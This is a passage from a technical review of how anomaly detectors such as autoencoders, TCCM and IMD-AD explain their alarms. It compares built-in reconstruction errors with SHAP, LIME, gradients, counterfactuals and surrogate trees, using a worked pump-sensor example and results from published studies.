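The pump is a hard case because the code depends mostly on the current. If the three sensors moved equally far, the broken one would get 67% of the blame and the explanation would be correct. With only two equally strong sensors, the broken one would get 50%, so the earlier record with one hot and one cold thermometer also ties here. A longer code makes smearing worse on average. In a linear autoencoder with *n* features and *d* numbers in the code, the faulty feature's share of the blame averages 1 − *d*/*n* over all the features that could be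 faulty. With 30 features and a code of ten numbers, this average is two thirds.

Nonlinear autoencoders have no such simple formula. But all their outputs depend on the code, which depends on all the inputs, so a fault in one feature can still disturb the reconstruction of the others.

### Contribution plots and a repair

Chemical engineers met this problem long before autoencoders became popular. Since the 1990s, they have monitored plants with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of sensor readings varies most. They keep the first few directions and track how far each new record is from its projection onto them. When this distance exceeds a limit, a *contribution plot* shows each sensor's squared error as a bar.

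These bars equal a linear autoencoder's errors. Bouman and Heskes cite a 1989 proof that a fully trained linear autoencoder compresses records into the same space as PCA. The engineers found that one faulty sensor could raise the bars of healthy ones, an effect their field named "smearing".

They also found a fix, which they call reconstruction-based contribution. For each sensor, it calculates how much of the total error would disappear after replacing that sensor's reading with the value that minimizes the error. For the pump, the total squared error is 1.64. Replacing the current of 3 with 0 removes all of it. The best replacement for the temperature is 0.9, which removes only 0.74, and the same is true of the vibration, so the broken current sensor now ranks first.

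If only one sensor is faulty and the healthy readings fit the model exactly, no other sensor can score higher than the faulty one, because replacing the faulty reading with the correct value removes the whole error. Another sensor can still tie with it, as with the two thermometers, where changing either reading to match the other removes the whole error.

The repair only requires dividing each squared error by 1 − *u*ⱼ² in a linear model, but a neural network requires a search for the best replacement value for every feature of every alarm. The repaired numbers also no longer add up to the score (for the pump they total 3.11). Because the detector doesn't compute them while scoring, the repaired explanation is post-hoc, though it names the correct sensor more often than the native one.

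### Anomalies that an autoencoder copies perfectly

Smearing affects records that have raised an alarm, but an autoencoder can also fail to raise one. If the pump's readings were (30, 10, 10), its load would be ten times the load that produces a current of 3. The record would still lie exactly on the line, so the autoencoder would reconstruct all three readings with zero error.

Bouman and Heskes show that every linear autoencoder has this blind spot. Let the columns of *V* be the directions that it keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction of a record *x* is then *xVV*ᵀ. Take any code *c* and let the decoder turn it into a record *a* = *cV*ᵀ. Its reconstruction is

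*aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*,

because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. The score of *a* is zero whatever the code was, and a larger code gives a record further away, so there are perfectly copied records at any distance from the training data. One-class training doesn't prevent this, since the argument holds even if every training record is normal.

Most real autoencoders are nonlinear and usually contain *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, often no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks of this kind on artificial data with two features. For a single round cluster of 100 points, they found an area well outside the cluster where the reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a lower error than in much of the cluster.

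Sigmoid units, which level off for very high and very low inputs, did better. With one cluster, the area of low error ended about where the data did. But with two clusters, a strip of fairly low error appeared between them, so a record in neither cluster could score lower than many normal ones.

They also tested images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder with a code of only two numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the possible codes for one whose decoded image the network reconstructed well. They found an image that resembles none of the three digits but has a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its training images all had errors of at least 1.61.

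Bouman and Heskes built these images deliberately, so the results don't measure how often real anomalies fall into blind spots. How easily they could find a blind spot also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some blind spots disappeared in one round of training and came back in the next. One area of low error outside the bulk of the data contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal, so it wasn't a fault.

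Bouman and Heskes recommend searching an autoencoder for blind spots before relying on it, because a user without labelled anomalies can't measure what it misses. A grid search is enough when the code has two numbers, and they suggest an optimisation method for longer codes.

When an autoencoder misses an anomaly, its reconstruction errors are near zero in every column, and an analyst who looks them up may take them as evidence that each reading is fine. COPOD and ECOD easily detect a record like (30, 10, 10), because each of its values is extreme. An autoencoder is better at detecting dependence anomalies such as (3, 3, −3), because it reconstructs them badly.

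### TCCM

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), a neural detector for tabular data that uses one-class training.

TCCM is based on *flow matching*, a method for training models that generate data. A flow-matching model learns a velocity for every position and time, and a point that starts as random noise and follows these velocities ends up as a realistic record. TCCM also learns velocities, but it directs them from each record towards the origin, which is the average normal record once the columns are standardised, and it doesn't move the records along them.

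A network *f* receives a standardised record *z* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and outputs one number per feature. Training looks for the network with the lowest average value of

‖*f*(*z*, *t*) + *z*‖

over normal records and random times. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This value is lowest if the network outputs −*z*, the step that leads from the record straight to the origin. The anomaly score of a new record is the same expression, usually with *t* = 1.

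For example, a payment might have a standardised amount of 4 and a standardised distance of −1.2. A perfect output would be (−4, 1.2). If the network outputs (−1.5, 0.9), the sum *f* + *z*, called the residual, is (2.5, −0.3). The payment's score is the residual's length, 2.52, and its explanation is the absolute value of each entry, 2.5 for the amount and 0.3 for the distance.

Li and colleagues call this explanation intrinsic, in contrast to SHAP and LIME, and describe it as "faithfully reflecting the model's internal reasoning". It takes no extra computation, which matters on large tables. TCCM took at most about three seconds to score a census dataset with 500 columns and almost 300,000 rows. It also had the best average rank among the 45 detectors in their benchmark.

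The parts don't quite add up to the score, since 2.5 + 0.3 is 2.8. The squared residuals add up exactly to the squared score. Using squares instead of absolute values would raise the amount's share from 89% to 99%, but wouldn't change the order of the features within a record.

#### A reconstruction error with the sign reversed

If *ẑ* is the negative of the network's output *f*, the residual *f* + *z* equals *z* − *ẑ*. This is the difference between a record and a copy of it, so it has the same form as an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

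Li and colleagues argue that TCCM is not an autoencoder, because it learns a velocity field and has no bottleneck. They compared it with an autoencoder that also received the time as an input, and TCCM was at least as accurate on eight datasets. The missing bottleneck is a real difference, but the velocity field is less of one, because the target −*z* is the same at every time *t* and Li and colleagues found that the choice of *t* hardly affects accuracy.

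Removing the bottleneck makes it less obvious why the detector works. A network that output exactly −*z* for every possible record would fit the training data perfectly but give every anomaly a score of zero. TCCM's network is large enough to do this for tables with up to 128 features, because its hidden layers have 256 ReLU units and copying a feature takes two, one for positive values and one for negative ones. Li and colleagues consider such a collapse highly unlikely and saw no sign of it in their experiments. The benchmark results support this view, but they also imply that TCCM depends on training not reaching that solution, so that the network outputs −*z* near the normal records but not everywhere.

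Li and colleagues also prove that anomalies score higher than normal records on average, assuming that the network treats an anomaly as if it were the nearest normal record, apart from some noise. The residual is then the difference between the anomaly and that record.

The pump's normal records lie on a line, and the nearest point on that line to (3, 0, 0) is (2.45, 0.82, 0.82), the same point that the linear autoencoder produced. TCCM would then spread the error across the sensors in the same way. It would attribute 25% of the total absolute error to the broken current sensor and 37.5% to each of the two healthy sensors.

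A trained network may behave differently from this idealised one, so experiments are needed to test for smearing in TCCM. Li and colleagues report two experiments on explanations. In the first, they treated images of the digit 1 as normal and images of 7 as anomalies, with each pixel as a feature. TCCM's AUROC was 0.76, and in the example images the largest residuals marked the horizontal stroke that a 7 has and a 1 lacks. A person would point to the same stroke, but there are only a few examples.

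The second experiment used artificial anomalies, made by changing known features of normal records. The residuals identified the changed features almost perfectly. But the normal records were drawn from a distribution with independent features. In the pump example, the errors spread because the features are correlated, so this test could not have revealed such spreading.

The "provably robust" in the paper's title means robust to small changes in a record. If the network's output changes by at most *L* times the change in its input, the score changes by at most *L* + 1 times that change. The proof applies to the whole residual, not only its length, so the explanation cannot jump suddenly either. The guarantee is useful only if *L* is small, and a stable explanation can still consistently name the wrong feature.

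### Comparing TCCM's explanations with SHAP

Szekeres-Kovács (2026), in *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching*, a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, compared TCCM's explanations with those of other methods. One of TCCM's designers co-supervised it. The four datasets were:

- CelebA, in which 39 yes-or-no attributes describe photographs of faces and the anomalies are bald people
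- Cover, which has ten measurements of forest land, with one type of forest as the anomaly
- MAGIC, which has ten measurements of simulated telescope images, with background events as the anomalies
- UNSW-NB15, which describes network traffic in 290 columns, with attacks as the anomalies.

In the first experiment, Szekeres-Kovács explained the highest-scoring records twice, once with TCCM's residuals and once by applying SHAP to the same TCCM model. For each method, she averaged each feature's share over these records and ranked the features by that average.

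She then compared the two rankings with *rank-biased overlap*. This measure adds up the shares of features that the two lists have in common in their top 1, top 2 and so on, here down to the top 10, with more weight on the top of the list. The weights for ten places add up to 0.65, so two identical rankings would score 0.65 instead of 1. Random rankings score above zero, especially when there are few features. The table also gives the average score of two random rankings and, in the last column, the fraction of the distance from that score to 0.65 that the result covers.

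| Dataset | TCCM's AUROC | Overlap with SHAP | Overlap by chance | From chance to identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.645 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0% |
| Cover | 0.977 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 34% |
| MAGIC | 0.808 | 0.433 | 0.303 | 38% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.997 | 0.244 | 0.010 | 36% |

The two methods agree no more than random lists would on CelebA, and their agreement on the other three datasets is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Szekeres-Kovács calls a value between 0.2 and 0.5 "moderate" agreement, but random rankings of ten features average 0.30.

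The thesis also reports rank correlations, including a statistically significant −0.62 on CelebA. The negative value is mostly an effect of the calculation, so it is weak evidence that the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. The calculation includes only features in at least one of the two top-ten lists, and it counts a feature missing from one list as 11th there. Two lists with no features in common would have a correlation of −0.86 even if the full rankings were unrelated.

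The individual rankings show the disagreement more clearly. On Cover, TCCM and SHAP both rank elevation first. On MAGIC, they have the same top two features in opposite order. On UNSW-NB15, SHAP ranks one particular destination address first, but that feature isn't in TCCM's top ten. On CelebA, TCCM's top features are arched eyebrows, a fringe and a blurry photograph, while SHAP's are chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin.

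SHAP's list for CelebA sounds more like a description of bald people, but a correct explanation of why TCCM flagged its highest-scoring faces would not have to mention anything related to baldness. Most of those faces were probably not bald, since the AUROC was 0.645 and only about 4% of the test photographs showed bald people.

#### Why two explanations of one score can differ

TCCM's residuals show which features the network's output is wrong on, while SHAP measures how the score changes when features are replaced with ordinary values.

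In the pump's record of (3, 0, 0), the temperature and vibration are already average, so replacing them with their averages doesn't change the score. Replacing the current with its average reduces the score to zero. SHAP would therefore attribute the whole score to the current, whereas the residuals would attribute only 25% to it. Both accurately describe the same calculation, but only the SHAP result would lead the engineer to the broken sensor.

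If TCCM spreads errors across features on real data, we would expect disagreement like that in the thesis. But SHAP's scores could also be inaccurate. They depend on the background data, and Szekeres-Kovács limited SHAP to 500 altered versions of each record to save time, which is few for a table with 290 columns. Nobody had marked which features were abnormal in any record, so the experiment can't show which method was more accurate.

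Averaging hides further differences. Suppose TCCM attributes one alert to the amount and another to the hour, while SHAP does the reverse. Their explanations differ for both alerts, but their averages are identical. An analyst handles one alert at a time, so measuring agreement on individual records would be more informative.

#### Other detectors on the same data

The second experiment compared TCCM's residuals with SHAP explanations of another neural detector, DTE, which estimates how much noise would turn a normal record into the one being scored. Szekeres-Kovács used only 100 records per dataset because SHAP was slow on DTE. The overlaps were 0.071 on CelebA, 0.444 on Cover, 0.335 on MAGIC and 0.493 on UNSW-NB15. On Cover and UNSW-NB15, TCCM's residuals overlapped more with SHAP's explanations of DTE than with its explanations of TCCM.

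One reason may be that TCCM's own rankings changed. On CelebA, its leading features were now a slightly open mouth, smiling and attractiveness, and none of the previous top three remained in the top ten. The records were different, and small differences in AUROC suggest that the model was too. Even so, an average explanation that changes this much between experiments is a poor guide to which features the detector relies on. But on MAGIC, the same three features led in every experiment.

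The third experiment tested whether TCCM balances accuracy and readability better than two older methods, Isolation Forest and a single decision tree. The tree had at most four levels, so it was short enough to read in full.

| Dataset | AUROC of the decision tree | TCCM | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.909 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Cover | 0.998 | 0.923 | 0.816 |
| MAGIC | 0.858 | 0.513 | 0.779 |
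| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.959 |

The tree performed best on all four datasets, but it was trained on labelled anomalies, while TCCM and Isolation Forest were not. A bank with reliable fraud labels may well prefer a short tree to either detector.

The comparison between TCCM and Isolation Forest is fairer, because both trained on the same normal records. TCCM was far less accurate than Isolation Forest on MAGIC, although Szekeres-Kovács concludes that it was "consistently" more accurate. Its score there was close to guessing, down from 0.808 on the same dataset in the first experiment. The thesis attributes the drop to the different split between training and test data, which is not a convincing explanation on its own because TCCM had more normal records to learn from this time.

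TCCM's feature rankings had little in common with those of the tree and the forest. On Cover, TCCM ranked slope direction first and elevation seventh, although elevation had ranked first in both earlier experiments. The tree and the forest both ranked elevation first and slope direction last. TCCM's rankings overlapped with each of theirs by just over 0.2, below the 0.30 expected by chance.

These rankings are harder to compare than those in the first experiment. The tree and the forest are different detectors, so they may really use different features. Szekeres-Kovács also calculated feature importance in both by shuffling each column and measuring how much the AUROC fell. This shows which columns help separate labelled anomalies from normal records across the whole test set, whereas a residual shows where one record differs from the network's output.

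Szekeres-Kovács recommends using TCCM's own explanations when the detector is accurate and adding a post-hoc method when it isn't. The experiments don't establish this rule, because TCCM was most accurate on UNSW-NB15 and Cover, yet its explanations differed from SHAP's about as much on those datasets as on MAGIC.

### A detector that is interpretable in another sense

The errors in both TCCM and autoencoders correspond to the original columns. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector without this property "interpretable".

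Their method, IMD-AD, builds on Deep SVDD, which uses a network to turn each record into a new list of numbers. The network is trained to fit the normal records into a small sphere in this new space, and a record's score depends on its distance from the centre. The network can end up sending every record to the same point, which makes the sphere as small as possible but the detector useless. IMD-AD counters this by pushing some labelled anomalies outside a second, larger sphere around the same centre.

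Yang and colleagues show that the weights of the network's last layer determine the sphere. If *w* is the list of those weights and *b* is the layer's added constant, the centre is −*w*/2 and the squared radius is 1 − *b*. Deep SVDD sets the centre and radius by rules of thumb, whereas IMD-AD learns them along with everything else. When Yang and colleagues limited the network's output to two numbers, they could also plot the normal records inside the circle and the anomalies outside it.

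On three tabular datasets, IMD-AD's average AUROC was between 0.943 and 0.964, and an autoencoder's was between 0.761 and 0.826. However, IMD-AD's training data included 10% of the anomalies, with labels. A much simpler method that also used labelled anomalies scored between 0.895 and 0.984, so the labels may account for much of IMD-AD's advantage.

The formulas for the centre and radius help a developer understand how the detector draws its boundary, but they don't show an analyst which column to check. A record's squared distance from the centre splits exactly into parts, one for each number in the network's output, but these parts have no known meaning outside the network, unlike an autoencoder's errors, which are in units such as amps and degrees.

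## Explaining a detector from outside: SHAP, LIME, gradients and surrogates

A post-hoc method can explain a detector whose internal values an analyst can't interpret, or one whose built-in explanation lists the wrong features. Most post-hoc methods change parts of a record and measure how the score changes. The results depend on both the detector and the replacement values.

### The Shapley formula

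Let *v*(*K*) be a record's score when only the features in the set *K* are present. If the record has *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*K*|! (*d* − |*K*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*K* and *j*) − *v*(*K*) ],

where the sum covers every set *K* that leaves out *j*, and |*K*| is the number of features in *K*. The second bracket is the change in the score when *j* joins the features in *K*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *K* come before *j*, so these weights add up to 1. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone and 1/3 for both together.

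Few detectors can score a record with missing features, so SHAP fills them in from background data. It takes the features in *K* from the record and the rest from a background record, scores the mixture, and averages the scores over all background records. Then *φ*ⱼ measures how much the score rises because feature *j* has its actual value rather than an ordinary one.

With 30 features there are over a billion sets, too many to try. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any detector, scores a random sample of them and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature. The coefficients approximate the Shapley values if a set that keeps *k* of the *d* features has a weight of

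(*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)],

where *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of such sets. With ten features, a set that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as a set that keeps five.

### Detectors that are already sums

SHAP adds no information if the score is a sum of single-feature terms, *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*_d(*x*_d). Adding feature *j* to any set of features replaces its background value with *x*ⱼ and leaves every other term the same, so the score always changes by *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) minus the average of *g*ⱼ over the background data. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, with weights that add up to 1, so it equals the same difference.

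PyOD's version of ECOD is such a sum. The payment from the earlier example had terms of 5.30 for the amount, 0.92 for the distance and 3.91 for the day's spending. If the 200 past payments are the background and no values repeat, the average term is 1.66 in every column. Subtracting this from each term gives the Shapley values, which are 3.64, −0.74 and 2.25. They rank the columns in the same order as the original terms.

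Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, prove that flagging a sensor by its Shapley value gives the same decisions as flagging it by its own score if the score of any group of sensors is the sum of its members' own scores and both thresholds are the best possible.

Running SHAP on this code can distort the scores it is meant to explain, because PyOD adds new records to the training data before scoring them. With three features and 200 background payments, SHAP creates 1,200 altered payments, half of which keep the amount of the payment being explained. If SHAP submits them as one batch, about 600 of 1,400 payments share the highest amount, and the amount's term in the score falls from 5.30 to about 0.84.

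DIAD also has terms for pairs of features. SHAP would split each of these terms between the two features, so the analyst would no longer see that the combination was unusual.

### The pump again

SHAP can be more useful for an autoencoder, because reconstruction error can be smeared across the inputs. In the pump record (3, 0, 0), the broken current sensor accounted for only 18% of the total squared error of 1.64.

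With the average record (0, 0, 0) as the background, SHAP correctly attributes the whole 1.64 to the current. The other two readings equal their background values, so their Shapley values are zero.

However, this success depends on the healthy sensors being at their averages. Suppose the pump runs at a higher load, where the three sensors should read (3, 1, 1), but the current sensor is stuck at 0. The total error for (0, 1, 1) is again 1.64. The current sensor's reading now equals its background value, so SHAP assigns it none of the score and assigns half to each healthy sensor. The raw errors assign 18% to the broken sensor.

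A short formula covers both cases. For a linear autoencoder and a background record *b* that it copies perfectly,

*φ*ⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)(*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ),

where *x̂*ⱼ is the reconstructed value. Each Shapley value is the feature's distance from the background multiplied by its reconstruction error. Averaging over many normal background records gives the same result as using their mean, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Nor does using the normal record closest to the faulty one. The closest possible normal record is the reconstruction itself, and the formula then gives (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)², the smeared errors that SHAP was supposed to improve on.

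### Antwarg and colleagues' method for autoencoders

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses kernel SHAP to explain the reconstructed values instead of the total error.

1. Sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.
2. For each of these, use kernel SHAP to find how the other features affected its reconstructed value.
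3. Separate the features that pushed the reconstruction away from the real value ("contributing") from those that pushed it towards the real value ("offsetting").
4. Show the strongest effects in a table, with contributing features in red and offsetting ones in blue.

One example is a large painkiller prescription for a 30-year-old man. The amount is 1 on its scale, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. His age, his lack of illnesses and a prescription five days earlier all contribute to this error. A recent car accident offsets it, and may mean that the prescription is legitimate.

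In the pump record (3, 0, 0), the temperature and vibration make up 82% of the error, so the method explains those two. It shows that the current pushed both reconstructions too high, which leads the engineer to the broken current sensor even though the current has the smallest error. If the sensor is instead stuck at 0 and the average record is the background, the current has no effect on the reconstructions and doesn't appear in the explanation.

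Antwarg and colleagues tried the method on 15,000 warranty claims at a car manufacturer, each with 1,000 features. Experts used the coloured tables to review the 114 most anomalous claims. In over 85% of these, the first one to three features explained the anomaly. The four experts interviewed afterwards said the tables showed them where to start. But nobody used a plain list of reconstruction errors to review the same claims for comparison, so it is unclear how much SHAP added.

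The next test used artificial records with six columns, in which the fifth was the sum of the first two and the sixth was the sum of the third and fourth. Antwarg and colleagues set an autoencoder's weights by hand to match these sums and put a random value into the fifth or sixth column of 5,000 records. An explanation counted as correct only if it named all three columns of the broken sum. All but seven did, and a larger background set corrected those seven. The method therefore finds the broken relationship reliably, but the test could not show whether it can tell which of the three columns was altered.

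### Predicting the absent features

SHAP fills in the features it removes without regard to the values of those that remain, although an autoencoder is useful because features depend on one another. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) instead averages the error over values of the removed features that are likely given the remaining ones. This calculation is exact for a version of PCA that assumes the data are normally distributed.

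Suppose the pump's normal readings follow the load exactly. A current of 3 alone then predicts a temperature and vibration of 1, and the completed record scores zero. A temperature and vibration of 0 predict a current of 0, and that record also scores zero. There is an error only when the current is included with another reading. The error is 0.90 with one healthy sensor and 1.64 with both, so the Shapley formula gives the current 0.85 and each healthy sensor 0.40. The result is the same for the sensor stuck at its average, because only the disagreement between the sensors matters.

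| Share of the score given to the broken current sensor | Record (3, 0, 0) | Record (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | 18% | 18% |
| SHAP, average record as background | 100% | 0% |
| SHAP, closest normal record as background | 18% | 18% |
| Takeishi's method | 52% | 52% |

Takeishi tested the method on specifications of cars sold in 2004, such as price, weight and engine size. Each of 957 trials replaced one of a car's 11 values with the highest value in that column. The Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for the raw errors. When the lowest value was used, the figures were 48% and 27%. This was a difficult test for the raw errors because the model kept eight of eleven directions, so a faulty feature accounts for only about 27% of the total error on average.

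The two explanations often agree on real anomalies. On ten public datasets, Takeishi found median correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. When Antwarg and colleagues applied SHAP to an autoencoder's total error, most of the top features were also those with the largest reconstruction errors. Neither result shows which explanation is correct, since nobody knew which features were abnormal.

Takeishi's calculation is hard to apply to other detectors because it needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, point out that estimating this distribution is unrealistic when the present values are themselves abnormal. They propose giving the absent features whatever nearby values produce the lowest anomaly score. Any remaining score must then come from the present features. Searching separately for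 every set of present features would take too long, so they run one search with all features free and one for each feature with only that feature fixed, then average the results to estimate those for larger sets. In the pump example, an exact search without the restriction to nearby values again gives the broken sensor 52%.

They altered one feature at a time in normal records from six datasets. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the altered feature, averaged over the datasets. It is 1 if the explanation always ranks that feature first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

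| Explanation | Gaussian mixture | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each feature | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Kernel SHAP, eight cluster centres as background | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Kernel SHAP, eight nearest normal records as background | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Lowest reachable score | 0.78 | 0.72 |

For the mixture, the separate scores measure how rare each value is on its own, and the new method did considerably better. For the autoencoder, the separate scores are the reconstruction errors, which did as well as the new method and much better than kernel SHAP with cluster centres. Takeishi and Kawahara think the separate scores did well partly because they had altered the features without regard to the other values.

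### Leaving the feature out

Another option is to fit a separate model to every set of features, which avoids having to fill in values for the missing ones. The two-thermometer example did this by averaging the chain rule over both orders. Blum and colleagues found that this approach can attribute a fault to a healthy sensor. They simulated two correlated sensors, only one of which was faulty. As the fault grew, the chance that a test based on the Shapley value also flagged the healthy sensor approached 100%.

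The thermometer example shows why. If the first thermometer correctly reads 0 and the second is stuck at 6, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 369. The first thermometer's Shapley value is 167, because its reading is very unlikely given the other. This value grows with the second thermometer's error, so a large enough error pushes it past any threshold. Testing the first reading alone would correctly find nothing unusual, but would also miss every dependence anomaly.

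In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) repeated the comparison with ideal classifiers that know the distributions of both normal and faulty readings. They considered two normally distributed sensors with a constant error added to the first. The Shapley value makes fewer mistakes than the single reading when the correlation between the sensors is close to 1, but more when it is close to −1.

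### Background data, impossible records and cost

Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, measured how much the choice of background matters. They used an autoencoder to detect fraud committed by players in a business simulation, and auditing experts marked the fields in the accounting records that revealed each fraud. The table shows the AUROC of the explanations, which is the chance that a marked field ranks above an unmarked one. *Integrated gradients*, described below, also needs a background record.

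| Background | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the normal records | 0.744 | 0.788 |
| All zeros | 0.821 | 0.844 |
| Nearest normal record | 0.560 | 0.549 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's search | 0.886 | 0.908 |

Every row used the same detector and the same frauds. The nearest normal record did worst, although it seems a natural choice because it shows what the record should have looked like. This may be because, as the pump formula shows, this background can bring back the smeared errors. But in Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, nearest neighbours did better than cluster centres, so no fixed rule for choosing the background is safe.

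Mixing two records can also create a record that could not exist. Tritscher and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of wire mesh, some with a bent wire. Replacing the bent part with the average of the training images leaves a blurred patch in the mesh, which is a new anomaly. Replacing it with the same area from the most similar normal photograph leaves visible seams, because the wires don't line up.

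The same thing happens with tabular data. Antwarg and colleagues took 400 anomalies from a network intrusion dataset and set the feature with the largest reconstruction error to its mean. This raised the average anomaly score from 0.0005 to 0.0011, when it should have lowered it. When such mixtures of original and substituted values score high, a Shapley value partly reflects how the detector responds to records that will never occur in use.

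Takeishi and Kawahara's search avoids high-scoring mixtures but can return anomalous inputs that the detector misses. On the mesh photographs, it found backgrounds that looked identical to the originals, including the bent wire, but the detector scored them as normal. With these backgrounds, the AUROC of integrated gradients rose from 0.641 to 0.962. The explanations mark the right pixels, but Tritscher and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret a comparison with a "normal" image that still shows the fault.

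Kernel SHAP is also slow. Takeishi and Kawahara follow its software's recommendation of 2*d* + 2,048 sampled feature sets for *d* features, or 2,108 for 30 features. With 200 background records, explaining one alert means scoring 421,600 records, so a bank with 200 alerts a day would score about 84 million records daily. Using fewer sets or background records saves time but adds noise, so two runs on the same alert can rank the features differently. With 11 or fewer features, the recommended number is enough to try every set, so only the choice of background records can change the result.

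### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also scores altered copies of a record. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original and fits a simple linear model to their scores, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. Kernel SHAP is a version of this procedure that uses the weights that produce Shapley values. In LIME, the user chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total.

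LIME uses the same kind of replacement values, so it has the same trouble with backgrounds and impossible records. In the pump record (3, 0, 0), with zeros as replacements, it would also assign everything to the current and miss the sensor stuck at its average. When Antwarg and colleagues replaced a column with random noise and retrained the autoencoder, LIME included the useless column in its explanations more often than SHAP did.

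### Gradients and relevance propagation

If the score changes smoothly with the features, its derivatives can explain it without altered copies. The simplest method, *saliency*, ranks features by the size of these derivatives. Derivatives can't explain detectors such as Isolation Forest and ECOD, because their scores change in steps and have a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

For a linear autoencoder, the derivative of the total squared error is twice each feature's reconstruction error. In the pump record (3, 0, 0), the derivatives are 1.09 for the current and −1.64 for each healthy sensor, so saliency ranks the healthy sensors first. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives 3.27 for the current and zero for the others. The product also did better on the accounting frauds, where Tritscher and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.881 for the product and 0.504 for saliency.

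Derivatives can also mislead where the score levels off, because a feature that raised the score a lot may have a derivative near zero at its final value. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging each feature's derivative along a straight line from a background record to the anomaly, then multiplying that average by the feature's change between the two records. The results add up to the difference between the two records' scores. For the pump, they equal the SHAP values with the same background, so integrated gradients also misses the sensor stuck at its average.

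*Layer-wise relevance propagation* needs no background record. It distributes the score backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, keeping the total the same until it reaches the input features. Autoencoders cause a problem because the input affects the score by two routes, once through the network and once in the final comparison with the reconstruction. The standard adaptation treats the input as fixed in the comparison, so it ignores the second route. On the accounting data, this adaptation had an AUROC of 0.653. Including the second route raised the AUROC to 0.880, but the feature contributions then no longer added up to the score.

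The method can also explain detectors that are not neural networks. Tritscher and colleagues describe neuralization, which rewrites a one-class support vector machine as an equivalent two-layer network. The first layer measures the record's distance from each of the training records that define the boundary, and the second takes a soft minimum of these distances. The method then assigns most of the score to the closest of these training records and divides each one's share among the features in proportion to their squared differences. This explanation is easy to understand because it compares the anomaly with actual normal records. But if the closest normal record to (3, 0, 0) is the point that the autoencoder reconstructs, the current again gets only 18% of the score.

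### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would bring the score below the threshold. For the night-time payment, which scored 7.5 against a threshold of 6, the explanation might be "At eight in the evening, this payment would not have raised an alarm." This is easier to act on than a list of shares, and an analyst can test it by scoring the changed payment.

Usually many changes would work, so the method looks for the smallest, and the result depends on how it measures size. For the pump record (3, 0, 0), the shortest move to a perfectly normal record ends at (2.45, 0.82, 0.82), which changes all three sensor readings and doesn't show which sensor is faulty. Changing the fewest features instead sets the current to 0, which identifies the current sensor as the faulty one. For the two thermometers that disagree, both measures give a tie, since changing either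 reading to match the other is enough.

The search can also end in one of the detector's blind spots, as it did with the mesh photographs. An invisible change to a photograph cancelled the alarm, which would show an analyst a weakness in the detector but not where the wire was bent. Tritscher and colleagues note that counterfactual research has developed methods for restricting the search to plausible records, and suggest using these methods to choose background data as well.

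### Surrogates

The methods so far explain one record at a time. A *global surrogate* is a readable model that imitates the whole detector.

*Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Papastefanopoulos, 2025) trains a decision tree to imitate a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that estimates how common each kind of record is.

1. Train the flow on unlabelled data.
2. Use it to generate twice as many artificial records as there are real ones.
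3. Label the artificial records with the lowest estimated density as outliers, up to a chosen percentage.
4. Train a decision tree to predict these labels.
5. Use the tree to classify real records.

The artificial records give the tree more examples of outliers to learn from. The flow took half an hour to train on the largest dataset (49,000 records), but the tree can then classify thousands of records in a few milliseconds.

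On each of 17 datasets, Papastefanopoulos ranked 24 detectors by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most anomalies and raises few false alarms. The tree had the fourth-best average rank, but the differences between the detectors were not statistically significant. The tree's F1 score ranged from 0.83 on a chemistry dataset to zero on two small medical ones. The other 23 detectors did not include the flow, so the ranking doesn't show how much accuracy the tree lost by imitating it.

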